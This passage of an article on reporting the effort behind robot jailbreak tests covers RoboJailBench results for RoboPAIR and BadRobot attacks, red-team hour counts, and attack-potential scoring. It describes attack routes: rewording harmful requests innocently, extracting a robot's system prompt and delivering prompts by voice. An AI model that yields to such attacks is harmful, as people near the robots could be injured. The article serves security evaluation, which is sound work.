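A paper can report monetary cost and computing time in a single sentence. Li, Luo and colleagues give the example of Eurekaverse, a system that generates training environments for robots. A full run costs about $15 in language model charges and takes about 24 hours on eight A6000 GPUs. Readers can update both figures as prices and hardware change, which they couldn't do with a description such as "low cost".

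### What RoboJailBench standardises

Robot researchers have recently begun to standardise other parts of a jailbreak test. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sets out 18 categories of harm, drawn from robot safety standards, Asimov's laws of robotics and accident reports. Each of its 590 scenes has an image, a harmful goal and a similar harmless goal, so a model that refuses everything would do badly. One scene pairs smashing a water bottle against a counter with putting it in a drawer.

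The team tested RoboPAIR and the three BadRobot attacks on Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, running each attack at its default settings. The benchmark measures how often attacks succeed, how often the model refuses harmful goals and how often it accepts harmless ones, but it doesn't measure queries, time or cost.

JailbreakBench, a 2024 chatbot benchmark that Robey helped write, stores the number of queries alongside each jailbreak prompt. RoboJailBench could add the same field to its public collection of prompts. But recording queries would not make the budgets equal. He and colleagues point out that many evaluations use the same requests and judge but run each attack with its original search settings.

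The next table shows the share of harmful goals that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 accepted when no defence was in place. Conceptual deception is the BadRobot attack that rewrites a request in more innocent terms.

| Set of scenes | No attack | RoboPAIR | Conceptual deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID (robot arms) | 3% | 17% | 37% |
| Robo2VLM (robot arms) | 1% | 25% | 29% |
| RH20T (robot arms) | 35% | 69% | 99% |
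| PhysicalAI-AV (driving) | 1% | 70% | 98% |
| RoboVQA (long tasks) | 25% | 78% | 96% |
| RJB-Instructions (all 18 categories) | 4% | 81% | 94% |

Conceptual deception did better than RoboPAIR on every set, although it needs only one target query per goal and RoboPAIR may use ten. A column for queries would have made this the paper's most striking result. The result might also be misleading because of how the team defined success. They told the model to answer "deny" if a request was malicious and "okay" if it was benign. A model that says "okay" to an innocently worded request may not have recognised the harm, and the test doesn't show whether a robot would go on to cause it.

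RoboPAIR's success rates on RH20T and the driving scenes are almost identical, but without an attack the model accepted 35% of the RH20T goals and only 1% of the driving goals. RoboPAIR therefore added 34 percentage points on RH20T and 69 on the driving scenes. BadRobot's safety misalignment attack succeeded on 30% of goals on RH20T and 11% on RoboVQA, less often than a plain request on either set. All five models tested without attacks accepted a larger share of harmful goals on RH20T than overall, so some of the RH20T goals may not be clearly harmful.

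### Comparing RoboJailBench with the 2024 result

In RoboJailBench, RoboPAIR's success rate ranged from 17% to 81% across scenes, with the same model, attack and settings. RoboPAIR had earlier scored 100% on the Go2, but the seven actions in that test could have been easier to obtain than most of RoboJailBench's goals, so the lower rates do not show that robots have become safer.

The two tests also define success differently. On the Go2, the robot had to perform the action. In RoboJailBench, no robot moved, and the model only had to answer "okay". This makes RoboJailBench easier for the attacker because no plan has to work, but its instructions also tell the model to look for malicious requests, which makes the attack harder and which a robot's ordinary system prompt may not do.

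Some successful jailbreaks might have gone uncounted. RoboPAIR's prompts often ask the target to begin its reply with a particular phrase and write out a plan, so a model that obeyed might use neither "okay" nor "deny". In the tests without attacks, Yeke and colleagues labelled such answers "unknown", but they do not explain how they counted them when testing attacks.

Readers can compare RoboPAIR with the other attacks on the same set of scenes, though their query budgets differ, and can also compare the sets with each other. Testing whether robots have become harder to jailbreak would require trying the seven actions from 2024 on a robot with a newer model, keeping the limit of ten rounds, and counting movements.

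Results for defences are also hard to compare. In tests by the developers of the RoboGuard filter, RoboPAIR succeeded against it 2.5% to 5.2% of the time. In RoboJailBench, RoboPAIR succeeded on 15% to 53% of goals with the same filter in place. Yeke and colleagues had to adapt RoboGuard to their scenes, and found that it sometimes dropped words such as "boiling" or "violently" when it turned an instruction into a plan.

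Even the higher rates may underestimate how often a determined attacker could succeed. Yeke and colleagues counted a success against RoboGuard only if the same prompt had also worked without the filter. This suggests that RoboPAIR found its prompts on the unprotected model and could not adapt them to the filter. An entry stating what the attacker had access to during the search would have settled the question.

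### How testers of chat models report hours

The AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a jailbreak. For requests related to biological misuse, the time rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. More recently, the institute's red team, which simulates attackers, took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest ChatGPT to provide hacking tips, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

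Such a figure applies only to one kind of request. According to Davies, jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers evidently protect some subjects much more carefully than others. A robot's maker might similarly put more work into preventing collisions than into preventing covert surveillance, so a tester should record the hours for each harmful action where possible.

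Davies also found that models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and that a model's capability was only weakly related to its resistance to jailbreaks, accounting for about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). A buyer therefore can't assume that a robot running a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

Anthropic has instead reported total hours across a group of attackers. In 2024 it tested Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a chat model's inputs and outputs. It estimated that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months without finding one jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions.

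Anthropic's figure is the combined time of many people who did not succeed, an average of about 16 hours each. The institute's figure of 7 hours is the time its specialists took to succeed. The two figures therefore don't show that this system was over 400 times as hard to jailbreak as the one the institute tested. To make such results comparable, testers would have to report the time to the first success or, if there was none, how long the most persistent person tried.

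Reporting how many hours a jailbreak took would be useful to the owner of a lobby robot. A visitor might well have ten minutes to spend on a jailbreak, but not seven hours, unless they could practise on another robot at home. Penn Engineering's figure of "just days" for RoboPAIR does not separate people's time from computer time.

### Scoring effort with attack potential

Security evaluators have a method for combining different kinds of effort into one rating. ISO/IEC 18045, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, calls the result the attack potential and derives it from five factors:

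- Elapsed time: how long it takes to find the weakness and carry out the attack.
- Expertise: how much skill the attacker needs.
- Knowledge of the target: how much the attacker must know about the product, and how hard that information is to get.
- Window of opportunity: how much access to the target the attack requires, and for how long.
- Equipment: what tools the attacker needs, from ordinary computers to purpose-built devices.

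Carmakers can use the same factors under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that an attack that takes little effort gets a feasibility rating of "high", and one that takes a very large effort gets "very low". According to a manual from the software company No Magic, the analyst chooses a level for each factor, each level has a number, and the sum of the numbers determines the rating.

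Smartcard evaluators score discovering an attack and using it separately, then add the two scores. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) explains that using an attack can be much easier than discovering it, for instance once someone has published a script on the internet. Searching for a jailbreak and delivering it by voice differ in much the same way.

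The next table scores RoboPAIR on the 2024 Go2 this way. For simplicity, it replaces the standard's numbers with a scale from 0 (nothing beyond what most people have) to 3 (something very few people have).

| Factor | Finding the prompt | Delivering the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1: days | 0: under a minute |
| Expertise | 2: programming an automated attack | 0: reading a sentence aloud |
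| Knowledge of the target | 1: a system prompt that the robot recites | 0: the finished prompt |
| Window of opportunity | 1: time with any Go2 to extract the system prompt | 2: a phone connected to the victim's robot, in a place where it can do harm |
| Equipment | 1: a Go2 and an OpenAI account | 0: a phone |
| Total | 6 | 2 |

The attack scores 8 out of 30, so it takes fairly little effort. Finding the prompt accounts for 6 of the 8 points. Robey and colleagues published a working prompt for each of the seven actions, which reduced the score to 2 for anyone with access to a Go2 running the same software. The attack success rate was 100% both before and after publication.

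Readers can also use the score to see where a defence would help. Hiding the system prompt would make a working jailbreak prompt harder to find, but no harder to use once found. Requiring the owner to approve each new phone would make any prompt harder to deliver, even one that works.

Estimates of the window of opportunity often depend on the maker's claims about the product, which testers should check. Common Criteria (2022), a free edition of the evaluation method in ISO/IEC 18045, tells evaluators to independently confirm any claim about how many login attempts are possible per minute. If a robot's maker says that the voice assistant locks after five refusals, a tester can check this in a few minutes by getting it to refuse five requests.

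### Objections to reporting effort

Effort scores are partly subjective. One analyst might give RoboPAIR 2 points for the expertise needed to find a prompt, while another might give it 1 because the code is now publicly available. If the boundary between two ratings lies at 8, that point changes the rating. ISO/SAE 21434 also allows other ways to rate feasibility, which do not always produce the same rating as this one.

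Testers can reduce the problem by having two people score the attack independently and by publishing the facts behind each score, so that readers can replace a judgement they disagree with. Researchers can also calculate some scores instead of relying on judgement. *WOLVES* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses simulation to estimate the window of opportunity for attacks on vehicles. The raw counts in the record need little judgement, so they are worth reporting even if nobody calculates a score.

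More seriously, counts of human hours go out of date as software takes over the work. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A search that once took an expert seven hours might soon take a few minutes of human attention and a night of computing. The old figure would still correctly describe the earlier test, but it would greatly overstate how well the system is protected.

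Because a figure in hours can go out of date, testers should record the date, the tools they used and the machine time alongside the human time. An owner can then see how old the figure is and ask for a new test before relying on it. Query counts can also go out of date when someone invents a more efficient attack, but a limit on queries to the robot still restricts any attacker who has to search for a jailbreak by querying it.

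Most entries in a detailed record would not help attackers, though some makers may worry that they would. An attacker who knows that a search took 200 queries still doesn't know which prompt worked. Yeke and colleagues publish the prompts themselves, which are far more useful to an attacker than a query count. A few entries could help, however, such as a statement that the robot recites its system prompt when asked, because an attacker would then know where to start.

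Testers can report such a weakness to the maker first and leave the entry out until there is a fix, as long as they say they have withheld something. Software companies have long handled security flaws similarly. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute see value in extending that approach to AI. They think programmes that reward people for reporting ways around a model's safeguards could be a useful defence.

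Finally, a buyer comparing several robots may want a single number instead of eleven fields. An attack-potential score would provide one, but it can give very different attacks the same total. An attack that needs rare equipment and five minutes might score the same as one that needs a laptop and several months. The first attack would worry the owner of a military robot more than the owner of a toy robot.

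A success rate at a stated budget is usually a better single number, because the buyer can match it to a particular attacker. For a lobby robot, it might be "12% of harmful actions within ten spoken attempts, by someone with no inside knowledge, on the November 2026 firmware". Without these conditions, the buyer could not tell whether the 12% applied to attacks by a passer-by or by the robot's designer. The full record can go in an appendix for anyone concerned about a different attacker.

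### A minimum record

A small team may not have the time to complete every field, especially if it is testing a physical robot. Six items cover most of what a reader needs:

- The version of the target and the date of the test.
- Any inside knowledge the attacker used, and how they got it.
- Where the search took place, and how the attack reached the robot.
- The maximum number of queries per goal, both to a stand-in and to the robot.
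- The number of goals achieved and attempted, and what counted as success.
- Human time, to the nearest unit: minutes, hours, days or weeks.

The list leaves out auxiliary calls and cost because a reader who knows the method can often estimate them. Nobody can reconstruct human time or a firmware version later, so the team should record both during the test. Unknown items are better marked "not recorded" than left blank, since a reader could take a blank to mean zero.

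For RoboPAIR on the Go2, the minimum record would fit in the caption of a results table: "The target was the Unitree Go2's voice assistant in 2024, probably running GPT-3.5. The attackers extracted the system prompt and function list from the robot, searched for prompts on OpenAI's API, and delivered them by voice through a connected phone. Each search used up to ten queries to a stand-in model, and each trial used one spoken prompt. All seven actions succeeded in five out of five trials each, judged by the robot's movement. The firmware, the number of extraction requests, and the human time were not recorded."
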